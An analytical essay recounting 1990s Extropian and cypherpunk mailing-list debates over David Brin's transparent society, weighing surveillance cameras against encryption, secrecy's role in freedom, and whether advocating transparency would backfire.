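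The window of opportunity answers only half of Hanson's question. It is a reason to think that public access to the powerful is still undecided, and a reason to hurry, but it does not explain why ordinary people have already lost their privacy. Brin attributed that loss to the superior technology of the powerful, which creates a problem for the rest of his argument. If the rich and the police are too well equipped for a privacy law to bind them, it is hard to see why a disclosure law would bind them either.

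Brin could have given a better defence by arguing that it is easier to inspect a known place than to prove that nobody has hidden a camera anywhere. Residents would notice if the picture from a police control room went dark, but nobody can check every lamp and smoke detector for a lens. This difference would justify treating cameras in police stations as feasible and a ban on hidden cameras as hopeless. The argument would not extend to rich men who meet in a private house, because their critics would not know where to look. Brin never gave up the assumption, and in 2016 he still wrote that it might be utterly hopeless to deny surveillance powers to the mighty.

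Other members doubted that ordinary people had to live in glass houses. Sullivan called this starting point "unproven". He accepted that cameras would fill public places, but thought people could keep their homes private, if necessary by sending tiny bugs to hunt down other tiny bugs. Clark put forward Hanson's reversed case as a forecast. He argued from mathematics that a user who doubles the work of encrypting a message can make it millions of times harder to break. For example, each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so twenty extra digits give an attacker who has to try every key about a million times as many. Clark also pointed out that people could adopt encryption without anyone's permission, whereas politicians would have to agree to transparency.

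Clark thought it absurd to ask a secret policeman to wear a camera round his neck. Many ordinary police officers now wear cameras, so he was too pessimistic about that, but he was largely right that officials would not let the public watch through them.

On 20 December Hanson wrote that nobody could do much to stop either encryption or webcams from spreading. He expected much more privacy online and much less in the physical world. His undated essay *Privacy and Policy* explains why the loss would probably be larger than the gain. To stay hidden behind a pseudonym, a person must prevent anyone from matching it with her ordinary life. A doctor who treated patients in virtual reality would have to disguise her face, her way of speaking and her favourite jokes, and keep her sick days from coinciding with her pseudonym's. A programmer doing separate month-long jobs might manage it, but Hanson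 expected most people to find it too much trouble. This argument supports Brin's forecast for most of life, but it does not support restrictions on encryption, which Hanson suggested removing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the two sides were defending compatible truths: people are freer when they know more about officials, and also when officials know less about them. Citizens and officials therefore need not have equal privacy, he argued. Hanson agreed that unequal privacy might be worth trying but warned that exceptions to openness by officials would be hard to limit. Governments negotiate over trade and pollution, for instance, and would be at a disadvantage if everyone knew their position.

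Hanson raised the same difficulty with Brin on 13 December. He said that a law that made leaders of all kinds live in full public view and left everyone else alone might satisfy most people on both sides. But if nobody could make that distinction, he argued, Brin had to explain how anyone could make the finer distinctions that would let generals keep military secrets.

### Has secrecy ever made people freer?

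In his first reply, Brin also challenged anyone to name a single case in which "selling masks and chadors to the poor" had increased freedom, and wrote that nobody could. He claimed that every increase in freedom had come with a greater ability of the masses to see what the mighty were doing, and summed up the score as zero percent against 100 percent.

Clark offered the example of people who sold false identity papers to Jews in Nazi Germany. The papers saved lives, but they did not make Germany freer. In a longer answer on 12 December, Finney wrote that for most of history people had escaped control by avoiding the soldier, the tax collector and the census taker. People were still leaving small towns, where everyone knew their business, for the anonymity of a city. Such people rarely appear in history books because they succeed by going unnoticed. Finney admitted that most of this was not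 quite what Brin had asked for.

Finney offered the American Revolution as his best example. The colonists had become used to being left alone, and they fought when Britain tried to reassert its rule. Brin cited the same revolution as the supreme example of accountability. The example is awkward for Finney because the colonists' independence had come more from distance and neglect than from secrecy. It is also awkward for Brin, because the men who wrote the constitution he admired met behind closed doors in 1787 and agreed to keep their debates secret.

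The secret ballot, which Clark also mentioned, is a much better counterexample. Before Britain adopted it in 1872, people voted in public, and a landlord could evict a tenant who voted against his wishes. Secrecy let tenants vote as they liked. It also made bribery less attractive, because voters could no longer prove how they had voted. This is very close to giving masks to the poor, and it made them freer. The system also depends on openness, since officials count the votes in front of witnesses and publish the totals, but it exposes the institution while keeping each citizen's vote secret, much as Yudkowsky recommended.

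Brin answered that Athens in its golden age was a democracy without a secret ballot. His example shows that some freedom is possible without a secret ballot, but a secret ballot might still add to it. Athenian juries also did vote secretly by the fourth century BC.

Anonymous pamphlets are a weaker case. *Anonymity and Authority*, a legal essay, gives the Federalist Papers as a prime example of valuable writing that anonymity may make possible. But Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, who wrote them, were not the little guy. Thomas Paine is a better example, since he published *Common Sense* anonymously in January 1776, when it was dangerous to call for independence. But an anonymous pamphlet hides only its author and works by making everything else public. Brin could accept such pamphlets without giving up much, because he already accepted anonymous whistleblowers.

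Brin's own evidence has similar problems. He cited Scandinavia, where people are free and can look up a great deal about their neighbours. This is a good example of freedom without much personal secrecy. But his claim that no large government had ever known as much about its people as the American one was probably false. Clark replied that the Soviet state knew where everyone worked and what they bought, and could find out the rest by beating people. The Soviet Union was also extremely secretive about itself, so its example cannot show whether the damage came from what the state knew about its people or from what it hid from them.

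Brin then overstated his case by writing that accountability had nearly always gone with freedom, while personal secrecy had varied "almost at right angles to freedom". Hanson objected that "the math just doesn't work". If secrecy is unrelated to freedom, Brin cannot oppose it as a threat to freedom. He could say that secrecy undermines accountability, but then secrecy should go with less freedom rather than vary independently of it.

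To make the objection exact, let r be the correlation between accountability and freedom, where 1 means they always rise and fall together. If secrecy is uncorrelated with freedom, its correlation with accountability must lie between −√(1 − r²) and √(1 − r²). That correlation must be 0 when r is 1, but it can be as low as about −0.31 when r is 0.95, which allows only a modest conflict between secrecy and accountability. Hanson therefore slightly overstated his case by calling the combination impossible, but Brin's argument depended on a serious conflict.

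Any historical test is also limited. Clark noted that nobody before had been very successful in limiting what governments could find out, but if strong encryption is new, the lack of earlier successes is weak evidence against it. Past experience is similarly weak evidence about cameras that everyone can use.

Lyle Burkhead, a list member who had no use for encryption and little faith in the transparent society, rejected the test. He conceded that no such example existed and asked, "But so what?" He asked Brin to name anything that had ever stopped "big guys with swords" from taking over. Brin had proposed giving the masses light sabers and making kings, priests and rich men walk around in their underwear. Burkhead replied that nobody can make such people do anything. He said people can join them or create a culture in which they do not want to be tyrants, as when George Washington refused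 to be king among people who despised kings.

Burkhead conceded too much, because the secret ballot is a counterexample. But he was right that Brin's test for secrecy was unfairly hard. Brin asked whether any resistance had ever defeated a tyranny by hiding, without outside help. Accountability does not defeat armed men without help either. It works where courts can punish officials and soldiers will obey the courts.

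By February 1997 Brin had narrowed his claim. He told Stentz that masks had never increased a society's "overall freedom", which leaves out refugees and others who escape alone. He had also told Finney that if tyranny came he would join the cypherpunks and use every secret technique he could, though he expected to lose. Years later, in Scientific American's *Does the Murdoch Hacking Scandal Signify the End of Privacy?*, he repeated the idea, saying that if tyranny came, hope might lie with "cyberpunks" in hiding. Brin therefore saw secrecy as a last resort, whereas Finney wanted it in place before anyone needed it.

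### Shame instead of law

One member asked Brin how he proposed to stop people from encrypting, especially powerful people with something to hide. The member also asked whether he wanted to force everyone to live in public or just hoped that they would. Brin answered on 16 December that the solution was partly cultural. Once people understood that freedom rests on accountability, they would be suspicious of secrets, and more suspicious the more powerful the person keeping them. They would come to see encryption as rude, silly and shameful. He added that the powerful depend on employees, who can leak documents. Brin expected the "paranoids" to win in the short term and maturity to prevail eventually, and he admitted that he did not have all the answers.

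The same day, Brin told Clark that adults would leave encryption to "paranoid little boys", except for necessary uses such as electronic cash. He added that people would set their software to discard anonymous abuse, and that women would avoid men who were fond of secrets.

Clark replied that nobody can shun a person for having a secret without knowing that he has one, and "the fact that I have a secret is a secret". Even if people did know he had one, he argued, it might not matter. He imagined running the best and cheapest painting company in Silicon Valley while everybody somehow knew he was hiding something. Intel would still hire him to paint its factory, IBM would still buy Intel's chips, and customers would still buy IBM's computers.

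Sean Hastings, who at first saw some merit in Brin's idea, thought that social pressure could preserve an open society once one existed. Customers would refuse to buy from a company that hid its plans, and neighbours would fear anyone they could not see. But he agreed with Clark that in a society where most people keep secrets, a company that reveals everything will lose to its rivals. Some upheaval would have to push society from secrecy to openness, and Hastings said only that this might happen.

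Hanson's *Privacy and Policy* describes a more gradual way for such pressure to build. If most people publish their school grades, others will assume that those who do not publish theirs did badly. The students with the best grades therefore have a reason to publish first, and the rest soon have to follow. This works because everyone knows that a former student has grades. It would not work on Clark's painting company, because a company that hides a plan looks the same as one that has no plan. Shame is therefore most useful against a body known to keep records, such as a police force, and least useful against a secret conspiracy.

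Hanson also worried about conformity. Suppose most people wear hats, and the few who refuse are mostly people whom others avoid for other reasons. Everyone else may then keep wearing hats to avoid being mistaken for one of those few, even if nearly all the wearers think hats are stupid. Brin wanted a society that tolerated eccentrics, but he was relying on social pressure, which often makes life hard for them.

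By 20 December Hastings had changed his mind. He reasoned that a secret worth keeping eventually has effects, so people in an open society would look for secrets behind events they could not explain. They would put a rival's good luck down to hidden knowledge, as villagers had once blamed witches when the milk curdled. Less successful people would persecute more successful ones, who could not prove that they were hiding nothing. Hastings still believed that such a society could last, but he no longer wanted to live in one.

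## Could a transparent society be reached? Objections of 1997 and 1998

In November 1997, six months before Brin's book came out, Damien Sullivan recommended the manuscript to the Extropians list and started a new argument. This time several members asked how anyone would get from the present to a transparent society. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who posted on both lists, thought that even if mutual transparency would be the best outcome, arguing for it would probably help bring about a much worse one.

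### Dai's argument

Dai first corrected Sullivan's statement that Brin would choose a surveillance society over an anonymous one. Dai pointed out that a surveillance society is not the same as a transparent one, where the spying goes in every direction. Sullivan surely meant the transparent kind, but if a sympathetic reader of the whole manuscript could confuse the two, voters and officials might as well. Dai added that Brin's society did not seem "reachable from the present". He expected people to be watched in their physical lives but anonymous online, with more and more of life moving online.

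Sullivan replied that in Brin's view nobody needed a plan, because cheap mobile cameras, quantum computers and better code-breaking would make society transparent anyway. The next day Dai asked how Brin would prevent two results if all these inventions arrived. One was that only the rich and powerful could afford privacy, by paying for private messengers, houses in the country and offices free of bugs. The other was that whoever owned the surveillance equipment would keep what it collected to themselves. Dai doubted that a government would install cameras everywhere and then let everyone use them. He also asked who would pay to break other people's codes and then give the messages away.

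If Dai was right, technology would expose ordinary people without anyone having to decide on it, but would expose the powerful only if they gave something up. He concluded that advocating a transparent society made a surveillance society much more likely but hardly changed the very small chance of a transparent one.

Hal Finney explained how this could happen on a cryptography list in August 1998. Perry Metzger had refused to support universal monitoring until every American could watch the inside of Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency, on television. Finney agreed, and complained that supporters of transparency were "getting a free ride on the issue of practicality" because both sides kept comparing idealised futures. He feared that their arguments would persuade people to accept widespread monitoring but fail to direct it at the people in power. The habit of debating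 idealised futures has lasted. A note added in May 2020 to a LessWrong essay in favour of a transparent society states that the essay examines only whether such a society would be good and stable, not how to reach it.

### When would advocacy pay?

Dai's conclusion can be written as an inequality. Take as a baseline the mixture of surveillance and privacy that would exist if neither extreme came about. Let Δt be the amount by which a campaign raises the chance of mutual transparency, and V how much better than the baseline that would be. Let Δs be the amount by which it raises the chance of a surveillance society, and H how much worse than the baseline that would be. The campaign is worthwhile only if

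Δt × V > Δs × H.

As an invented example, suppose V and H are both 100, and a campaign raises the chance of transparency from 2 to 3 percent and the chance of a surveillance society from 40 to 50 percent. The expected gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10. The campaign would be worth it only if transparency were more than ten times as good as surveillance is bad.

Now suppose Brin is right that the cameras are coming whatever anyone says. Without a campaign, the chance of a surveillance society is 90 percent, and a campaign shifts five percentage points of that to transparency. Δs is now negative. The campaign gains 5 from the added chance of transparency and another 5 from the reduced chance of surveillance. Brin and Dai could therefore agree about how good or bad each society would be and still disagree about whether to campaign, because they could disagree about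 whether a campaign produces more cameras or only changes who can see the pictures.

Dai gave no evidence that advocating transparency produces more cameras. Britain had installed hundreds of thousands before Brin's book appeared. Grossman (2008), covering a conference for *The Register*, cites the law professor Michael Froomkin's observation that the book was widely laughed at and reviled, so it probably added little to surveillance. It probably added little to transparency either, though, and Dai's argument depends on the ratio between the two.

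The order in which people lose their privacy also matters. In February 1998 a list member who posted as Hara Ra compared transparency to disarmament, because somebody has to disclose first, and added that the control freaks want it to be you. Anders Sandberg was reminded of Trevor Goodchild, the dictator in the cartoon *Æon Flux*, who announces that everybody will watch everybody but keeps some dirty secrets for himself. If citizens lose their privacy first and the reform then stalls, the result is a surveillance society. But if the reform stalls after opening only police stations and ministries, the public can watch officials and everyone else still has privacy, which many cypherpunks would have welcomed. Dai's argument is therefore strong against a campaign for more cameras, but weak against one for public access to the cameras that officials already have.

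Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog later gave mostly the second kind of advice, after critics complained that an article on the benefits of mass surveillance had not shown how to obtain them. The blog recommends filming everything the police do, strengthening freedom of information laws, putting cameras in boardrooms and tracking who uses personal data. Brin praised the list in a comment. But the blog also recommends not trusting privacy laws and posting almost all recordings online, which would expose ordinary people even if cameras were never installed in boardrooms.

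### Sullivan's defence

Sullivan answered both of Dai's points on 7 November. To the objection that the rich would buy privacy, he replied that Brin expected spying, for instance with cameras over keyboards, to improve faster than concealment. People who went to great lengths to hide would also attract attention. Sullivan admitted that he could not remember Brin addressing the point very directly. His argument about attention is not strong, because rich people can buy a good deal of privacy without appearing to want it. Someone who buys a house in the country, for example, may seem only to like the country.

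Sullivan pointed out that the United States already had a Freedom of Information Act, that shops already sold cheap cameras, and that a company was about to launch a commercial spy satellite. He thought that owners of surveillance equipment might well want to sell to everyone for their own purposes. He also thought officials would release pictures from government cameras if the public wanted them, since "We do live in something like a democracy, after all."

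The satellite example turned out to support both men. In September 1999 Space Imaging launched a satellite and offered to sell anyone its pictures, which showed objects about a metre across. Until then, usually only governments could obtain pictures that detailed. But when the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, its government bought about two months of exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the country, so no one else could buy them. Sullivan was right about small cameras but mostly wrong about the police, who have kept control of their footage.

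Critics returned to the forecast in early 1998. In February Finney repeated his objection that complete openness would eventually require force, because some people would always find privacy worth paying for. John Clark argued that an open society would be unstable because anyone who kept a secret would have an advantage over everyone else. Sullivan replied to Clark in March that Brin's openness did not depend on people giving up secrets voluntarily, because better snooping would uncover them, and that secrets would be hard to keep and risky to use.

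Clark also objected that someone who knew exactly how an open network worked could break in and rewrite the records. Sullivan said that other people and their watchdog programs would monitor the records, the network and one another. Even the cables might raise an alarm if someone tampered with them.

These are reasonable arguments that secrets would be hard to keep, but Dai had asked who would learn them. A spy agency that can read everyone's messages has no need to publish them, and may prefer that nobody knows it can. In the same post Sullivan wrote that a few social decisions would still matter, including whether private street cameras were legal and whether everyone could tap in and watch the police station. This conceded much of Dai's point, because if public access to the police station needs a political decision, technology alone will not bring it about. Sullivan expected a mixture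 of openness and secrecy that would keep changing as each side invented new tools.

Brin (2016), in *In the struggle for freedom of information, technology, not politics*, later offered Estonia as proof that such decisions are possible, calling it his open city "coming alive". He describes a state database of health, income, insurance and benefits that lets citizens pay their taxes in ninety seconds and supervise the officials who run it. This is good evidence against the claim that a government will never share access to its own system. But Estonia is a small country that built much of its administration from scratch after 1991. Brin also notes exceptions for sensitive matters such as defence and for current police investigations, and Dai would have expected these exceptions. The system also relies on encryption, since Estonians use secret keys on their identity cards to prove who they are.

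Even where citizens get access, it may be worth less than Sullivan hoped. He had told Finney that he would not much mind someone keeping a dossier on him if he had equivalent dossiers on the collectors and on those in power. A member who signed himself Mark called this nonsense. He argued that if the federal firearms bureau is listing gun owners to raid them, knowing which guns the agents own does not help the owners. In his view, such knowledge could only stop officials from being hypocrites or encourage them to write themselves an exemption. He was too pessimistic about voters, who might use the information to get a law changed. But his example shows that equal information does not protect people from an unequal law, which lowers V in the inequality.

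### The cost of hiding

Dai also objected that even if people could reach Brin's society, they could still hide things there. Hiding would take more resources, and he did not know whether the total waste would rise or fall.

It is hard to tell whether cameras would raise or lower total spending on secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that people keep 100 secrets and spend $1 protecting each, or $100 in total. If cameras raise the cost to $5 per secret and people keep only 40, they spend $200. If the cost rises to $50 and only one secret is worth that much to protect, they spend $50. Total spending rises only if the cost per secret grows by a larger factor than the number of secrets shrinks by. A society that makes secrecy difficult but not impossible might therefore spend more on hiding than one where it is easy.

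As an extreme case of transparency, Dai imagined a cheap implanted chip that let anyone read the wearer's memories and thoughts but not change them. He asked whether everyone should have to wear one and did not answer, but he said the world would be better if everyone wore one. The chip would eliminate all the waste that comes from people hiding information from each other. That waste presumably includes failed bargains as well as the resources spent on concealment. For example, a buyer who would pay $120 and a seller who would accept $100 could not lose the sale by bluffing. Dai was attracted to complete transparency, so his objection to Brin did not come from valuing privacy for its own sake. He doubted that partial transparency would bring part of the benefit.

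He was more cautious years later, in the LessWrong discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Follow-up to: Blackmail*. The comment that Mowshowitz credits to him suggests that privacy might help people avoid wasteful signalling, meaning spending money or effort to show what kind of person one is. The comment cites an economic model in which employers cannot see how productive applicants are. For illustration, suppose that 80 percent of workers produce 100 and the rest produce 50. If nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average, 90. Now suppose that applicants can get a degree that teaches nothing useful and costs productive workers 15 and unproductive workers 60. Productive workers get the degree, earn 100 and keep 85. The others earn 50, since a degree would leave them with only 40. Both groups end up with less than the 90 they earned when nobody could signal.

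Dai's chip would remove this waste, because employers could see productivity directly and nobody would need the degree. The model therefore supports his original worry about partial transparency more than it undermines the chip. Mowshowitz's argument, which does apply to the chip, is that when others reward and punish people for what they do and think, people choose both with that audience in mind. A chip wearer might put great effort into thinking acceptable thoughts, which would also be a waste.

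### One moral code or several

Reilly Jones (1998), in *"Transparent" Monoculture*, accepted that universal watching can work. He said that monasteries and early Puritan villages in America had practised it as "Holy Watchfulness", with substantial benefits, because everyone agreed about what counted as a sin. He thought it would fail between groups whose deepest ideals conflict.

Jones was a religious conservative who regarded abortion and euthanasia as murder and resented paying for them through taxes. He argued that people in his position have to organise politically and begin in secret, because opponents who could see every meeting would know their opening moves in advance and could block them. Secrecy matters more to a minority, which often needs time to organise before others try to stop it, than to a majority, which can win a vote without surprising anyone. This weakens a reply Brin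 could make, that Jones would see his opponents' meetings too.

A better-known case supports Jones. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the main organisation campaigning for the rights of black Americans. Members whose names had become public elsewhere had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the organisation could keep its list private. Publishing the names of white segregationists in return would not have protected anyone, because many of them were proud of their views and held most of the power in the state.

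Sullivan replied to Jones the same day. He denied that openness would make everybody alike in any harmful sense. He said that great cities were becoming alike as places where people could find anything and be anyone they wanted. He expected their residents to share only a few basic rules, such as not killing or abusing other members of society. These rules do not settle Jones's main example, abortion. People who disagree about abortion mostly agree that killing members of society is wrong, but they disagree about who counts as a member, and surveillance cannot resolve that disagreement.

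Sullivan thought that Jones had missed a far stronger objection, that transparency might work too well, as it does in villages and small towns, where everyone knows everyone's business and people who are different often leave. He added that small-town scandals often involve leading citizens who escape this scrutiny and misbehave behind closed doors. In August 1998, Finney raised a similar danger, a dictatorship of the majority. Laws that people routinely ignored would suddenly become enforceable, and conventional morality would leave less room for anyone unusual. Practical Ethics accepts this and suggests repealing drug laws before perfect surveillance arrives. But voters would have to become more tolerant first, and the spread of cameras doesn't guarantee that they will.

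They also disagreed about foreign enemies. Jones asked how an open society would defend itself against hostile countries that could examine its citizens' lives in minute detail. Sullivan cited the physicist Edward Teller, who had argued during the Cold War that American openness was a strength because it helped science, markets and government more than it helped Soviet spies. Sullivan wrote that events had not proved Teller wrong. But the United States won the Cold War while keeping many military secrets, so its example supports openness in science and commerce but offers little evidence about a country that keeps no secrets.

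Jones, like Dai, doubted that the powerful would ever consent. He found it ludicrous to expect the very rich to let their servants observe them in total detail. Sullivan answered that nobody had to be altruistic, because each person wants everyone else to be open. If they all pry into one another's affairs, the result is transparency, which he called "Mutual Assured Surveillance". This argument assumes that servants can pry about as well as their employers, which Dai had denied.

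Jones's own remedy was secession. In a post of April 1998 he argued that accountability protects people only while they share basic purposes or at least tolerate one another's, and that once they stop doing so, a group's only option is to leave. He cited the common people of the Roman Republic, who several times walked out of the city until the ruling families made concessions. These walkouts were highly public, and they worked because Rome needed the people who had left. A small minority would not have that power if its neighbours were glad to see it go.

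### Does accountability require watching people alone?

In his review of the published book, Peter McCluskey wondered whether holding someone accountable requires knowing what he does when he is alone, or only what he does when he deals with other people. He granted that Brin might be right if the main dangers were bribes and plots to assassinate presidents, which can harm people who never meet the plotters. But he thought most corruption was more like the sugar import quotas, which survive even though anyone can look them up.

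For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quota costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings each of 5,000 growers $200,000. The growers will vote, lobby and donate to keep it, but hardly any household will change its vote over $10. Filming the growers' meetings with politicians would add little, since anyone can already see from the law who benefits. McCluskey thought that citizens could find out about this kind of harm as long as the government acted through published laws. He thought they lacked a principled opposition to all such favours, which would give them a reason to care about each one.

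The example shows that visibility is not enough when the benefits go to a few people and the costs are spread over millions. It does not rule out secret corruption, since McCluskey knew only about cases that somebody had already exposed.

McCluskey was also unconvinced by Brin's faith in reciprocity. Brin wrote that the best weapon against intolerant people was to expose their own minor sins. McCluskey replied that this works only if everyone has roughly equally important things to hide. A teacher who would lose her job if parents learned that she was gay gains little from learning that one of them drinks too much. He also imagined future cases, such as a computer program with enough human qualities to deserve rights, which would be safer doing business anonymously if ordinary workers feared its competition. He concluded that helping minorities hide from hostile majorities mattered more than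 uncovering secret plots.

McCluskey also questioned Brin's hint that the governments of Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933 fell partly because of limits on what they could find out. Brin describes both governments as weak and blind. McCluskey knew of no link between deliberate limits on government information and conquest by tyrants, and he noted that Brin had not compared these governments with similar ones that stayed free.

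McCluskey was more hopeful than Brin on one point about getting officials to open up. Brin held that criticism is healthy for a nation but dangerous for a king or tyrant. McCluskey agreed that it is dangerous for one official to invite more criticism than his colleagues face, but doubted that officials lose when all of them face it. He wrote that Hitler and Stalin risked sudden death if they overlooked an enemy, while Nixon and Clinton had a better idea of who their enemies were. If he is right, officials resist disclosure partly because none of them wants to go first, and a law that binds them all at once would meet less resistance than Dai expected.

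McCluskey did not think a stable society had to be open about everything. Cypherpunks kept their finances and sex lives secret but published their software so that anyone could look for flaws in it. He thought a society that likewise kept personal lives private but opened its workings to inspection would be at least as stable as any Brin had proposed.

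## Encryption against cameras: the cypherpunk reply of 1998 and 1999

McCluskey's compromise requires a way to keep personal lives private. John Clark, who had argued with Brin in 1996, thought encryption could do this without any privacy laws. On 29 June 1998 Dan Clemmensen wrote to the Extropians that Brin was stating the obvious, since surveillance technology was improving exponentially and nobody could stop it. The next day Clark (1998) agreed in *The end of privacy?* that the growth was exponential, but thought it favoured people with secrets. He repeated his 1996 claim that doubling the work of encrypting a message makes breaking it millions of times harder.

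### Why longer keys favour the sender

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another. A key of n binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, and a longer key adds very little to the sender's work. DES, the American government's standard cipher since 1977, used 56-bit keys, which have about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. PGP encrypted the text of a message with a 128-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, times as many attempts as trying every 56-bit key.

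Less than three weeks after Clark's post, John Gilmore's team at the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of them. Trying them all would have taken just over nine days. The same machine would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. If code-breaking machines doubled in speed every eighteen months, cutting that time to nine days would take 72 doublings, or 108 years.

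Clark's "millions" was a cautious estimate; in March he had written "billions" in *Truth Machines and Open Networks* (1998). Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys, triples the sender's work and makes the best known attack take about 2⁵⁶ times as long. RSA gains less from longer keys because factoring a number is much quicker than trying every key. Going from 1,024 bits to 2,048 makes the owner's decryption take about eight times as long and the best factoring method of the 1990s about a billion times as long.

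All these figures assume that nobody finds a better way to break encryption. Damien Sullivan had warned that a new algorithm or a quantum computer might defeat encryption everywhere at once. Clark replied that a practical quantum computer would change the world so much that nobody would worry about their e-mail. His reply is poor because an agency can store messages for decades and read them once it has a quantum computer.

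### The camera over the keyboard

In March 1998 Sullivan summarised another of Brin's arguments: "encryption is no good if I can watch your keyboard, or read your computer." A longer key does not help, because the watcher sees the password, or sees the message before the sender encrypts it. Nick Bostrom made the same point in 2019. Brin titled a January 2017 blog post "Encryption is not the answer".

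The cypherpunks had known about this problem for years. In September 1995 Buford Terrell told them that cameras in cash machines and at airline counters threatened privacy more than FBI wiretaps did, and that PGP was no protection against the cameras. May (1995) agreed in *Surveillance a Growing Problem*, calling surveillance technology "very nearly an equal threat" to the government's attempts to weaken encryption. But he opposed lobbying for limits on what private people and companies could record. He recommended encryption, digital money and teaching people to arrange their own privacy, though none of these prevents cameras from recording people.

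Six weeks later, *mental cryptography*, by the anonymous cypherpunk Mad Scientist in the Middle (1995), proposed that people worried about video should encrypt in their heads. The user would agree on a secret key in advance with a trusted computer, which would do the heavy calculations, and then scramble each message mentally before typing it, so a camera would record only gibberish. One suggested cipher, RC4, has simple steps but requires the user to keep track of 255 bytes. Another, WAKE, requires memorising a large table once and then keeping track of four 32-bit numbers. Hardly anyone could keep updating those 128 bits without a mistake.

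Encryption protects information only while it is scrambled, and it cannot hide a person or a room from a camera. Suppose a woman writes a pamphlet at home, saves it, e-mails it to a printer and pays with digital cash. Encryption can protect the saved file if the police seize her computer while it is locked, and it can protect the e-mail on its way. A chain of remailers can conceal whom she is writing to, and digital cash of the kind the cypherpunks wanted would conceal who paid. But a camera in her room can film her face, her fingers and the text on her screen, which she has to unscramble to read, and street cameras can follow her when she collects the printed pamphlets.

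Clark doubted that anyone could film everybody all the time. He argued that there was not enough wireless bandwidth, that people could block or jam the signals, and that the wave nature of light limits how small a camera can be. The last limit is real, but a camera with a lens one millimetre wide could still see which key a finger is pressing from three metres away. The smallest detail a lens can distinguish is about 1.22 × λ × d ÷ D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, d the distance and D the width of the lens. For green light, that is about two millimetres in this example. Jamming does not stop a camera that stores its pictures until someone collects it.

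Bandwidth and storage were serious obstacles in 1998, mainly because they were expensive. In March 1999 Bill Stewart, another cypherpunk, calculated that a camera sending pictures at the speed of an ordinary modem would fill about 600 megabytes of disk a day. One such camera for each of roughly 275 million Americans would have filled about 165,000 terabytes a day, far too much to store at the time. At $20 a terabyte, a plausible price for hard disks in the 2020s, storing each day's pictures would cost about $3.3 million.

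A stronger reply came in September 1998, after Dan Fabulich told the Extropians he took Brin to mean that encryption would be pointless once someone could steer a fly-sized camera into a house. Mark (1998), in *Brin (was Re: Capitalism)*, answered that people would wear head-mounted displays and choose letters with their eyes, and later connect the hardware to their brains. His better argument was that finding him and sending a thousand tiny cameras to watch him type would be much harder than searching everybody's unencrypted e-mail for keywords on a central server.

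Later estimates support him. In *The Case for Privacy*, an essay in the Nakamoto Institute's collection, the economist David Friedman put the cost of hardware to listen to every telephone call in the United States at less than $1 billion, or under $4 per person. In 1993, American police spent $52 million on legal wiretaps under fewer than a thousand court orders, or more than $50,000 per order, because officers had to listen to the calls. If encryption forces an agency back to something like these wiretaps, it can still watch anyone it chooses, but it cannot afford to watch everyone. This protection will weaken if people fill their homes with cameras and microphones that outsiders can switch on.

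### A private internet in a public world

If encryption protects messages but not rooms, privacy might increase online while it disappears everywhere else. Hanson had forecast this in 1996, and Christine Peterson's review of Brin's book credits the technologist Mark S. Miller and Friedman with the same idea. Friedman thought this might be a good exchange. The authorities, and perhaps everybody, would know what people did physically, but most of what mattered, including ideas, arguments and many transactions, would have moved online, where encryption would protect free speech better than the Supreme Court could.

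Friedman's own example shows the weakness of this hope. He wrote that Salman Rushdie was still alive, fifteen years after Iran's rulers had called for his death, because people who want to punish a writer have to know where he lives. In 2022 a man stabbed Rushdie on stage at an advertised lecture in New York State. A writer who is already famous has to stop appearing in public to hide, because a pseudonym only works for someone whose name nobody knows.

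Finney (2001), in *George Orwell marries Ayn Rand*, expected cameras to make most physical crimes almost impossible to commit without getting caught, while electronic messages became harder to monitor. Four days later he credited Hanson with the idea and added Hanson's warning that anonymous communication depends on cables and computers, which governments can restrict. He still thought that free communication would prevent an Orwellian dictatorship, and that voters would decide which laws the cameras would be used to enforce, after a debate nobody could censor. By 2008 Finney was less enthusiastic, and told a cryptography list that advising people to confine their illegal acts to the virtual world was not very appealing.

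### Finney on perfect law enforcement

On 9 August 1998 Finney considered what would happen if hardly anybody could hide. In the previous year or two he had seen many proposals for making law enforcement almost completely reliable in a liberal Western democracy. Brin's cameras were one way to do it. Another was the infallible lie detector in Jim Halperin's novels. It would defeat encryption too, because the police could ask suspects what their messages contained.

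Finney understood the attraction of enforcing every law, including against the people who passed it. He wrote that people want the rule of law and not the rule of man, and that such enforcement would seem a step in the right direction. In theory a coup would be impossible, because the plotters could not organise in secret. But he asked how much people would have to give up. Steve Simmons replied that he mostly agreed with Brin, though he recommended two novels about the risks, one of them Brin's *Earth*.

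The argument about coups applies best to those led by a few colonels who need surprise. A popular president who already commands the army may not need much secrecy. In 1992, Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was closing Peru's Congress, and polls found that most Peruvians approved.

Perfect enforcement would also make existing penalties far harsher. If the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one offence in a hundred, someone who speeds to work and back pays an average of $4 a day. If the police caught every offence, the same driver would pay $400 a day. Legislators would have to reduce many penalties before introducing such a system, or ordinary people would face ruin for habits the police had long tolerated.

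### The debate at crit.org

Finney sent his readers to an online debate at crit.org, where the Foresight Institute had posted two chapters of Brin's book. Greg Burch, a director of the Extropy Institute, had told the Extropians about the debate on 28 June. Ka-Ping Yee (1999), who wrote the site's software, reports that it had been available since July 1997 and let anyone comment on any phrase of any web page.

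In *Foresight web enhancement*, Tanya Jones explained the system to an audience at Stanford in 2000. A reader typed crit.org in front of a web address, and the server fetched the page and put a small coloured triangle wherever somebody had commented. The colours distinguished general comments, questions, support and objections. Nobody could delete a comment. Peter McCluskey had written the part that turned e-mail archives into web pages.

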